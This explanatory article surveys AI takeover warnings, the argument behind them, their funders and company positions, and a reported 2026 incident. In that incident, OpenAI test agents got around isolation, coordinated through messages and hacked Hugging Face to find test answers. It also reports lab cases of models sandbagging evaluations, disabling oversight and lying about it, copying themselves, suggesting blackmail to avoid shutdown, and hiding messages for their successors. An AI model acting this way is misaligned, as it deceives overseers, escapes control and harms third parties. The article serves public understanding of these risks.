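# AI Takeover Warnings: Who Makes Them, Who Gains from Them and How They Are Received

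## What is an AI takeover, and how did warnings about it become public?

An AI takeover is a scenario in which AI systems irreversibly gain decisive power over people, against human wishes. Mathematicians raised the possibility in the 1950s, but for decades it interested few others apart from some philosophers and science fiction writers. By September 2026, heads of companies that build the most capable AI were warning of it, and the UN Security Council had heard a speech about it. Critics suspect the companies of profiting from the alarm. Readers need to know the content and origins of the warnings to judge that suspicion.

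Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people have no clear way to regain control. An AI takeover is the extreme case. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, reserves the term "loss of control" for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, uses a broader definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Under that definition, it is enough that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

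Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. A system can be misaligned without being malicious or conscious, and most examples so far are minor. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. Newspapers often confuse it with artificial general intelligence, a looser term for AI that matches or surpasses people across a broad range of tasks. AI takeover is one of several existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

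Misuse differs from takeover because people do the harm, with AI as their tool. In 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported that hackers, very likely backed by the Chinese state, had used its AI against about 30 companies and government agencies, a case recounted by The Korea Times in *AI industry debate*. Even an engineered plague would count as misuse if people planned it, as RAND Corporation researchers imagined in a report described by Gulf News in *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*. Job loss is also separate, since a firm that replaces its clerks with software has not lost control of the software. Takeover also excludes harms that AI already causes or is accused of causing, such as discrimination, fraud or environmental damage. These distinctions are not always clear. Bengio and colleagues point out that a person could deliberately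 instruct an AI system to escape control, and they treat the slow erosion of human control through over-reliance on machines as a related problem.

### The argument

Most versions of the takeover argument rest on five claims. The first is that developers will build systems that can outmanoeuvre people and institutions. Bengio and colleagues list the abilities that would matter in such a system, including planning far ahead, deceiving and persuading people, evading monitoring and copying itself to new machines.

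The next claim is that some of these systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend. Developers train a modern model by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and what it learns can differ from what they meant. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another, human feedback made models better at convincing their evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at finding correct answers. Bengio and colleagues cite both as ways misalignment arises.

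A capable system with an unintended goal would have reason to seek power and avoid being switched off, because money, computers, access and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this in 2003 with a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible, which ends up turning the whole Earth into paper clip factories. The machine bears people no ill will, but they and the things they need are in its way.

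People would normally notice such behaviour and correct it, so the argument also depends on correction failing. The evidence that it could fail comes mainly from laboratories. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when a prompt is a test. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities when researchers told them that a high score would restrict their release. Given a goal to achieve "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it.

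The last claim is that a takeover cannot be reversed. The system has spread to too many machines, or gained too much control over things people depend on, for anyone to undo the damage. If people can still turn a bad system off, the harm it causes is an accident rather than a takeover.

Because each claim depends on the ones before it, moderate disagreements compound. Someone who gives each claim a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets about 3 per cent for the whole argument, while someone who gives each claim 90 per cent gets about 59 per cent. Two careful people can therefore look at the same experiments and reach estimates that differ by a factor of about twenty.

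Sceptics most often reject the claim about capability. When Bengio and colleagues summarise why some experts find catastrophe implausible, they list doubts about capability first, followed by the belief that monitoring will identify and prevent dangerous behaviour. The computer scientist Andrew Ng made the point about capability in 2015, when he compared worrying about the existential risk of AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an advisory council at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told Gulf News that the doomsday arguments are "sci-fi".

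Other critics accept that machines may become very capable but deny that they would seek power. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that natural selection gave humans their drive for dominance, and that a machine with a different origin need not share it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, has likewise said that AI would have no desire to take control. Defenders of the argument reply that a machine would not need such a drive to seek power, only a goal and enough competence to work out what would help or hinder it. That reply addresses Pinker's point about instinct, but experiments are needed to find out whether systems trained like today's will pursue goals so single-mindedly.

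### The idea before the companies

Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from humans, and less than a decade later the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people might be unable to stop intelligent machines from pursuing their own objectives. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how machines might become that powerful. In a 1965 paper on what he called the ultraintelligent machine, he argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Each generation could then build a more intelligent successor, which Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

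Few people worked on the condition over the next few decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, did more than anyone to revive interest in it. In 2000 he co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Over the following decade he argued, in papers and a great many online essays, that an advanced AI would not share human values unless someone worked out how to give it those values, and that nobody knew how. His readership was small and devoted. Bostrom, then at Oxford, made related arguments in academic work, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought them to a general audience.

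Famous people took up the subject that same year. Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he compared developing it to summoning a demon. Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December that full artificial intelligence could "spell the end of the human race".

OpenAI did not exist when they spoke. Musk, Sam Altman and others founded it a year later, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, is older than Bostrom's book but decades younger than Good's paper. The companies therefore did not invent the idea of takeover to sell anything, though the dates don't show whether they have since found it useful. The histories of the warnings and the companies are closely linked, since Musk warned about AI and then helped start a company in the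 field.

### Why the debate grew in 2026

Until recently, the public argument centered on thought experiments and on who had signed public statements, such as the 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by more than 350 researchers and executives. Evidence from working systems then began to accumulate. Before the February 2026 launch of the *International AI Safety Report*, its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, spoke to Transformer for its article *Yoshua Bengio* about concerns that had been "only theoretical until this year".

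The Report's conclusions were still cautious. Bengio and colleagues found that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Loss of control would require sufficient capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a setting that offered the opportunity. They judged that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, with tools, rather than only answering questions) could not yet work autonomously for as long as loss of control would require. In a laboratory, one model had copied what researchers presented as its own code to a new server, but models could not reliably complete key steps of this process outside the laboratory. They described the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk as unusually ambiguous. On 1 July, Global Issues reported a starker finding from the UN panel in *'The science is here'* (2026).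 The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence of cases where they already do not.

A much larger case followed within two weeks. OpenAI was testing how well agents running on several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and mostly from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both barriers, left each other messages, pooled what they learned and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages were among those 198.

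Many agents had already obtained a correct answer by cheating but carried on for days, because the published version of the test also required proof of the proper method. OpenAI's version did not check the method, so the break-in gained them nothing. Some agents recorded that the activity was unethical and took no part. One held back, then went ahead after another agent posted a "GO" message with a six-minute deadline. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July.

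Within days, Anthropic made a similar admission, that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. In early August Meta reported that one of its models had found ways around another company's digital security. The Korea Times noted that some observers pointed out that people had switched off some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and safety researchers who had left his company went public with their fears. On 23 September Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents had done things that would be crimes if a human had done them (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

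The incident at Hugging Face is the best documented of these, and it is the clearest example outside a laboratory of an AI pursuing unintended goals. The UN panel, quoted in Common Dreams's *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, distinguished this from ordinary error because a system makes fewer random mistakes as it becomes more competent, but a system with the wrong objective gets better at pursuing it. The incident also shows, on a small scale, AI agents seeking power as a means to another goal. The agents sought internet access, passwords and control of servers because these helped with a test, and OpenAI observed that some stopped working on their own tasks to gather access for the group. Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira, who worked on its report, stressed to Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That is reassuring about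 malice, but the argument that AI could take over does not depend on malice.

The failure of correction is harder to interpret. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several signals, and OpenAI concedes that an internal team saw some of the behaviour in late May. Yet the company had run the test without the protections that surround its public products. It says that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software can cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also says that the monitoring system it was using by late August, had it been running in July, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If those figures are right, they favour the sceptics who trust in monitoring, at least for present systems and when the monitoring is in use. But the figures are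 OpenAI's own, and during its investigation the company had used hindsight to improve its monitor's ability to spot this kind of behaviour. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but Fortune reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, although the behaviour had first appeared in May.

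The record contains no evidence that the agents sought to rule anyone, and nothing irreversible happened. Once OpenAI's staff understood what was going on, they stopped the test runs and quarantined the model chiefly responsible. The incident was therefore not a loss of control by the standard of Bengio and colleagues, but it came close by the UN panel's, because for some days nobody was reliably directing or constraining the agents. Bengio, who chairs the Report and co-chairs the panel, said that all three conditions had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". Because he holds both positions, the Report and the panel are not wholly independent sources.

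The July events made part of the February assessment out of date. Agents that shared discoveries with one another kept up an intrusion into a real company for days, which is more sustained work than Bengio and colleagues had thought feasible. The agents have not shown that they can survive a determined effort to shut them down, which a takeover would require. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI draws the immediate lesson that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, and the graver one that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it declines to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI agents will remain controllable.

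## Who outside the companies promotes caution, and who pays for it?

University scientists, nonprofit researchers and campaigners were warning about takeover long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Some want governments to make developers show that their systems are safe, some want the whole field to slow down, and others want it to stop, either for a set time or until certain conditions are met. Opponents call them all "doomers", from professors who want safety tests to campaigners who want a treaty. Much of the nonprofits' money has come from wealthy technology donors, and two of the most influential were early investors in Anthropic.

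### From testing to a ban

The best-known scientists in this group are Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". He added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). In March Bengio told Canada's House of Commons that it was unacceptable to deploy dangerous models that could evade human control.

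Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, puts the burden of safety on developers. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release for the Future of Life Institute, quotes him asking for "adequate safety measures" for a technology that its own developers say could cause extinction. This requirement is milder than a ban only if developers can meet it. If nobody yet knows how to show that a superintelligence would stay under control, requiring such proof would stop development until someone finds out how.

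In a slowdown, developers keep building, but slowly enough for safety research and the law to catch up. Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged roughly this in September. A pause means stopping for a period, and its advocates usually want it only for the largest systems.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, wants the strictest measures. Its president, Nate Soares, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he considers the death of everyone on Earth the most likely outcome. His colleagues drafted a treaty to prevent this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would prohibit training a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Developers would need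 official approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.

Scher and colleagues set these limits low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the computation allowed by the upper limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, which could let developers reach the same abilities with less computation.

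A common objection to any halt is that less careful developers would carry on. Scher and colleagues accept that this would happen if only one country halted, and estimate that an American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They therefore want the United States and China to lead a worldwide coalition, which would impose sanctions on countries that refused to join and disrupt their projects if necessary. Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly in Time magazine in 2023 that countries that broke the limits should face air strikes on their data centres, according to International Business Times.

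Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up useful AI and the American lead, and would create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also admit that governments currently lack the will to adopt it. They still prefer it to testing and licensing because they believe regulators know no better than companies how to align a superintelligence. People who favour testing have to believe someone can learn how to align one while development continues.

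The larger campaigning groups are less uniform. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit whose president is the physicist Max Tegmark, called for a pause in 2023 and a prohibition in 2025. In February 2026 it launched what it called a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state safety rules. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, is best known for a statement that doesn't call for any particular policy. ControlAI, which is based in Britain, and PauseAI, which wants AI development paused, campaign among the public. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, complained of a "massive awareness gap" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

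### Three open texts

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the first of three widely reported open texts, on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance. The letter also called for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

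They warned of propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as loss of control. A few days later, FLI explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. Elon Musk and Bengio both signed the letter. Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

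Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, which was just one sentence long. Its signatories agreed that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Bill Gates and several Chinese scientists, as well as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Microsoft and Google executives also signed, "but notably not Meta", according to the Center's announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*.

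Unlike the pause letter, the sentence doesn't mention fears about jobs or propaganda, which could attract signers who care little about extinction. Signing it is therefore clearer evidence of concern about extinction than signing the letter, but weaker evidence of willingness to act. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei could sign without promising to test, slow or stop anything, and their companies went on building larger models.

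FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, is nearly as short but calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably. Hinton and Bengio signed again, and the signatories were much more politically diverse than before. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, among the supporters. Hardin adds Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, as well as evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope and five Nobel laureates, but names no head of a frontier developer.

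The signatories disagree about whether the statement calls for a ban. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The wording better supports the second reading, because under the statement even a safe superintelligence would remain illegal until the public wanted it. A rule that only demanded safety would let a company proceed once it had shown that its system was safe.

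By August 2026 the superintelligence statement had 134,015 signatures and the pause letter 31,810, according to the Future of Life Institute, which counts them itself. Those totals are a poor guide to how many people fear a takeover. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 of the signatories. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not envisage the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University who signed the letter, "disagreed with almost every line".

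The signatories signed the letter mainly to get attention from developers, regulators or the public. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, thought nothing else would have drawn as much attention from the press or regulators. Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia thought the letter gave companies "some cover" to be cautious. The signatories' worries included misinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, job losses, concentrated power and damage to the environment.

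Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a university course, without peer review, and the people who replied to their email may differ from those who ignored it. The paper is still good evidence that some prominent people signed the letter for reasons other than fear of extinction. The interviewees were right to expect little from the letter. The Decoder concluded in 2025 that it had made headlines but had no effect on the industry's pace.

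### How common the concern is among researchers

Surveys show what researchers think better than signed letters do, because they also reach people who would never sign one. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, most recently in December 2024, and published the latest results in September 2026. It invited people who had published at six leading conferences and journals, and analysed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

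AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. Many researchers who work neither for campaigning groups nor for the companies that warn of takeover therefore consider the danger more than negligible.

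The figures need careful reading because only about 10 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, and those who did may be more or less worried than their colleagues. Small changes in wording also produce very different answers. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the date they gave for the same chance of every occupation being automated was 2098. AI Impacts does not know why the two dates are 56 years apart. People whose forecasts shift that much are unlikely to have a settled estimate of the chance of extinction. The survey's leader argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust its methods are.

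Surveys of AI researchers probably underrepresent those at frontier developers, because their companies publish less than they used to. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth in AI's abilities. If that difference holds more widely, a survey with too few company researchers will make the profession look more sceptical than it is, but 25 interviews are too few to establish that.

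Being concerned about catastrophe is not the same as supporting a pause. When AI Impacts asked respondents which speed of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose faster, 29 per cent the current speed and 34 per cent slower. The share who wanted much slower development rose from 5 to 9 per cent in a year. Far more respondents, 72 per cent, wanted more research on AI safety, which is compatible with any speed of development.

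Takeover is not the main worry for most of these researchers. Asked about the next thirty years, 83 per cent said that AI's ability to help spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. A researcher can, without contradiction, give extinction a 10 per cent chance and worry more about a harm that seems almost certain. Campaigners who quote the 10 per cent and critics who quote the 3 per cent are both reporting researchers' views accurately, but the figures come from different questions.

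The same ambiguity affects claims about what experts believe. The Philadelphia Inquirer writes that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. That is compatible with the AI Impacts survey, which asked about danger at any time. A more basic objection comes from Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group. She told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable, so that people can prove or disprove them. Her objection is strong against the percentages, which no experiment could check. It is weaker against the claims behind them, such as the claim that AI agents will get around the barriers people put in their way, because researchers can test those.

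More evidence about present systems may not bring the two sides together. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists rarely disagreed about current facts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, agreed on the state of the technology and on how terrible extinction would be. They differed on how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are an odd sample of experts, but this pattern would help explain why the events of July did not end the argument.

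### Donors and paid videos

Over the past decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade leading institutions that existential risk from AI deserved their attention, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. It names Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn as two of the most influential. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gives through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Tallinn, who made his fortune as an early employee of Skype, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The money helped train people who found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

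This spending gave the groups access to experts and officials but did little to move the general public. In research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, the public ranked existential risk last among their concerns about AI. In 2025 the groups began to pay for online videos. FLI launched a programme that has since funded 30 projects, and its application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month. That would come to $1.2 million a year, much less than the donors had spent earlier.

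ControlAI's results show why the groups pay established creators. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the popular science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. In Berkeley, the Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60 per cent of what they made during the fellowship dealt with AI's effects on society. Videos about automation at work would meet that condition, so the creators did not have to mention extinction.

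Sponsored creators do not necessarily share their sponsors' views. Hank Green, who made the sponsored SciShow episode, said he leans towards thinking it is "silly to think AI would kill us", and his personal channel has featured critics of AI hype as well as a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. The pressure to exaggerate comes partly from audiences. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, told the Berkeley creators about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. He said the video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, after which it drew 10 million views.

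### Did the donors manufacture the movement?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. If he means that donors invented the fear, the evidence is against him, because the warnings are decades older than the donors' money and the AI Impacts respondents work across the whole field. He is largely right if he means that donors turned a scattered concern into a profession with salaries, training and a publicity budget. Most causes need money to reach the public, so the funding doesn't make the concern false, but it does make the number of nonprofits and videos poor evidence of how many people came to the view on their own.

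Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic, and super PACs (American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections) accuse the AI safety community of promoting regulation that would favour the company. Coefficient Giving, which Moskovitz funds, declined to comment to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and Tallinn did not respond. Anthropic has said that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

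An investor in Anthropic could gain from rules that the company can meet more easily than its rivals can. But the same investor would lose heavily under MIRI's proposed treaty, which would stop Anthropic from training new models anywhere near the size of its current ones. The investments are therefore a plausible motive for supporting moderate regulation, but they don't explain support for a ban well.

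Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised the company's safety practices, denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he sees "a real risk" that many are too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. In his view, ties between donors and companies would make the movement too timid. Both suspicions could be justified, for different organisations, and finding out which is more common would require comparing each group's grants with its demands.

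The movement's opponents also have wealthy backers. Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump support super PACs that seek to minimise restrictions on the industry, and Sacks recently launched another. These backers' financial interest in light regulation is at least as direct as the safety donors' financial interest in Anthropic's success.

Some opposition comes from outside the companies. In July 2023 BCS, the British professional body for information technology, organised a letter from people in the field rejecting "the nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords". Fortune (2023) reported that BCS had already dismissed a halt to development as unrealistic and helpful to bad actors. Its chief executive, Rashik Parmar, proposed that "licensed and ethical professionals" should create and manage AI instead. BCS registers such professionals, so it too could benefit from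 what it recommended.

Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit that works on fairness and accountability, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money has polarised the field. She said policymakers now see AI safety as something either to embrace or to resist, when they need to give more attention to AI's effects on civil rights.

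## Which companies warn of takeover, and which dismiss it?

Most "Big Tech" companies don't promote takeover warnings, although critics of the warnings often blame them. The term usually means Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and lately the chipmaker Nvidia. Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls doomsday talk irresponsible, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg used the same word years earlier. Google is the main exception, because Demis Hassabis, who chairs its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, shares the concern about takeover. The loudest warnings come from Anthropic and OpenAI, younger companies that were still private when their chief executives called for a slowdown in September 2026.

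The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* and Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’* collected most of the statements in the table below. Dario Amodei's statement comes from his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Zuckerberg's much older one comes from a live broadcast on Facebook. Amazon replied through a spokesperson, not its chief executive, Andy Jassy.

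| Company and speaker | Statement | Date | Position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Dario Amodei | "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" | 12 September 2026 | Warns, and wants a slowdown | Amodei |
| OpenAI: Sam Altman | "we need to pace the frontier" | 12 September 2026 | Warns, and backs a slowdown | The Indian Express |
| Google DeepMind: Demis Hassabis | "Dario's essay points towards the right path forward" | September 2026 | Warns, and wants a standards body | The Indian Express |
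| xAI: Elon Musk | "Dario is right" | 12 September 2026 | Warns, but doubts research will slow | The Indian Express |
| Microsoft: Satya Nadella | "this cannot be controlled by a handful of entities" | 13 September 2026 | Backs outside auditors, and wants AI spread widely | The Indian Express |
| Amazon: a spokesperson | "We don't see it as a choice between progress and safety" | September 2026 | Does not back an industry-wide slowdown | Financial Express |
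| Meta: Mark Zuckerberg | Doomsday scenarios are "pretty irresponsible" | July 2017 | Rejects the warnings | Facebook broadcast |
| Nvidia: Jensen Huang | "Scaring people is unnecessary. It is irresponsible." | September 2026 | Rejects the warnings | Financial Express |

An executive can back a slowdown without predicting a takeover. Amodei puts loss of control first when he lists the risks of AI, but Microsoft's Nadella wrote mostly about who should own AI and benefit from it. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, sounded more worried than Nadella when he described an OpenAI incident in which models altered the record of their own reasoning to leave messages for later versions of themselves.

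### How their positions changed

In a blog post of February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May 2023 he told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models, and he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction the same month. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". By September 2026 he was calling for a slower pace, and said OpenAI's leaders had been discussing one for weeks.

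Altman's view of the danger changed less than his view of what to do about it. His 2015 post can't have been meant to advertise a product, since he had none to sell. His later positions are harder to separate from OpenAI's interests, because by then he was running a company that new rules could help or hurt.

Musk had warned about AI since 2014, yet he announced a competing AI company, xAI, in July 2023, before the six-month pause he had called for that March would have ended. After endorsing Amodei's essay, he said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing models internally.

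Musk has also proposed that developers let their competitors examine new models for security risks before release, as Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes*. Amodei's company, Anthropic, is a major customer of Musk's data centres, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

When Zuckerberg dismissed doomsday scenarios in 2017, Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". Zuckerberg has since become somewhat more cautious. In July 2025, when he announced that Meta would pursue superintelligence, he wrote that it would raise "novel safety concerns" and that the company would have to be careful about which models it released openly. This is ordinary caution about a product, and much milder than Amodei's warnings.

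Huang's position hardened within weeks. In August 2026 he said laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). In September he told CBS News that predictions of AI destroying humanity within a few years had no basis in science (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings*, 2026). He put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero. He also said that other AI leaders who say otherwise must have ulterior reasons, which gave Hong (2026) the headline *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*.

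His two statements are compatible, because a company can slow itself down without joining a coordinated slowdown. Huang gave the zero in response to claims that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, so someone could agree with him about 2030 and still fear a takeover in 2045. He also doesn't dismiss the recent break-ins. Hong (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* that by October Nvidia was stepping in to prevent further breaches by AI agents.

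Huang accuses AI companies of emphasising danger because they plan to sell cybersecurity products. He also has a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that developers train their models on and would probably get fewer orders if AI development slowed. These interests don't show that either side is wrong.

### Amodei's call for a slowdown

Amodei's warnings grew more specific during 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed his 38-page January essay on the danger that superhuman AI would cause civilisation-scale damage. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello, and called for governments to have authority to intervene when companies deploy dangerous systems. In September, he called for the companies to improve their models more slowly.

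Amodei gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because developers increasingly used it to build the next generation of AI. This is recursive self-improvement, which I. J. Good expected to end in an intelligence explosion, and Amodei fears that it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He argued that every developer should act as if the incident had happened to it, since similar but milder ones had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

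He worries that in six to twelve months, a swarm of agents about as misaligned as the July agents but more capable could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He puts the potential cost at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects the damage to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without better safeguards.

That would be a grave loss of control, though not yet a takeover, because people might still recover from it. The six to twelve months run from March to September 2027. He wrote that a swarm "could" be capable of this and gave no probability, so he would not be proved wrong if it did not happen in 2027.

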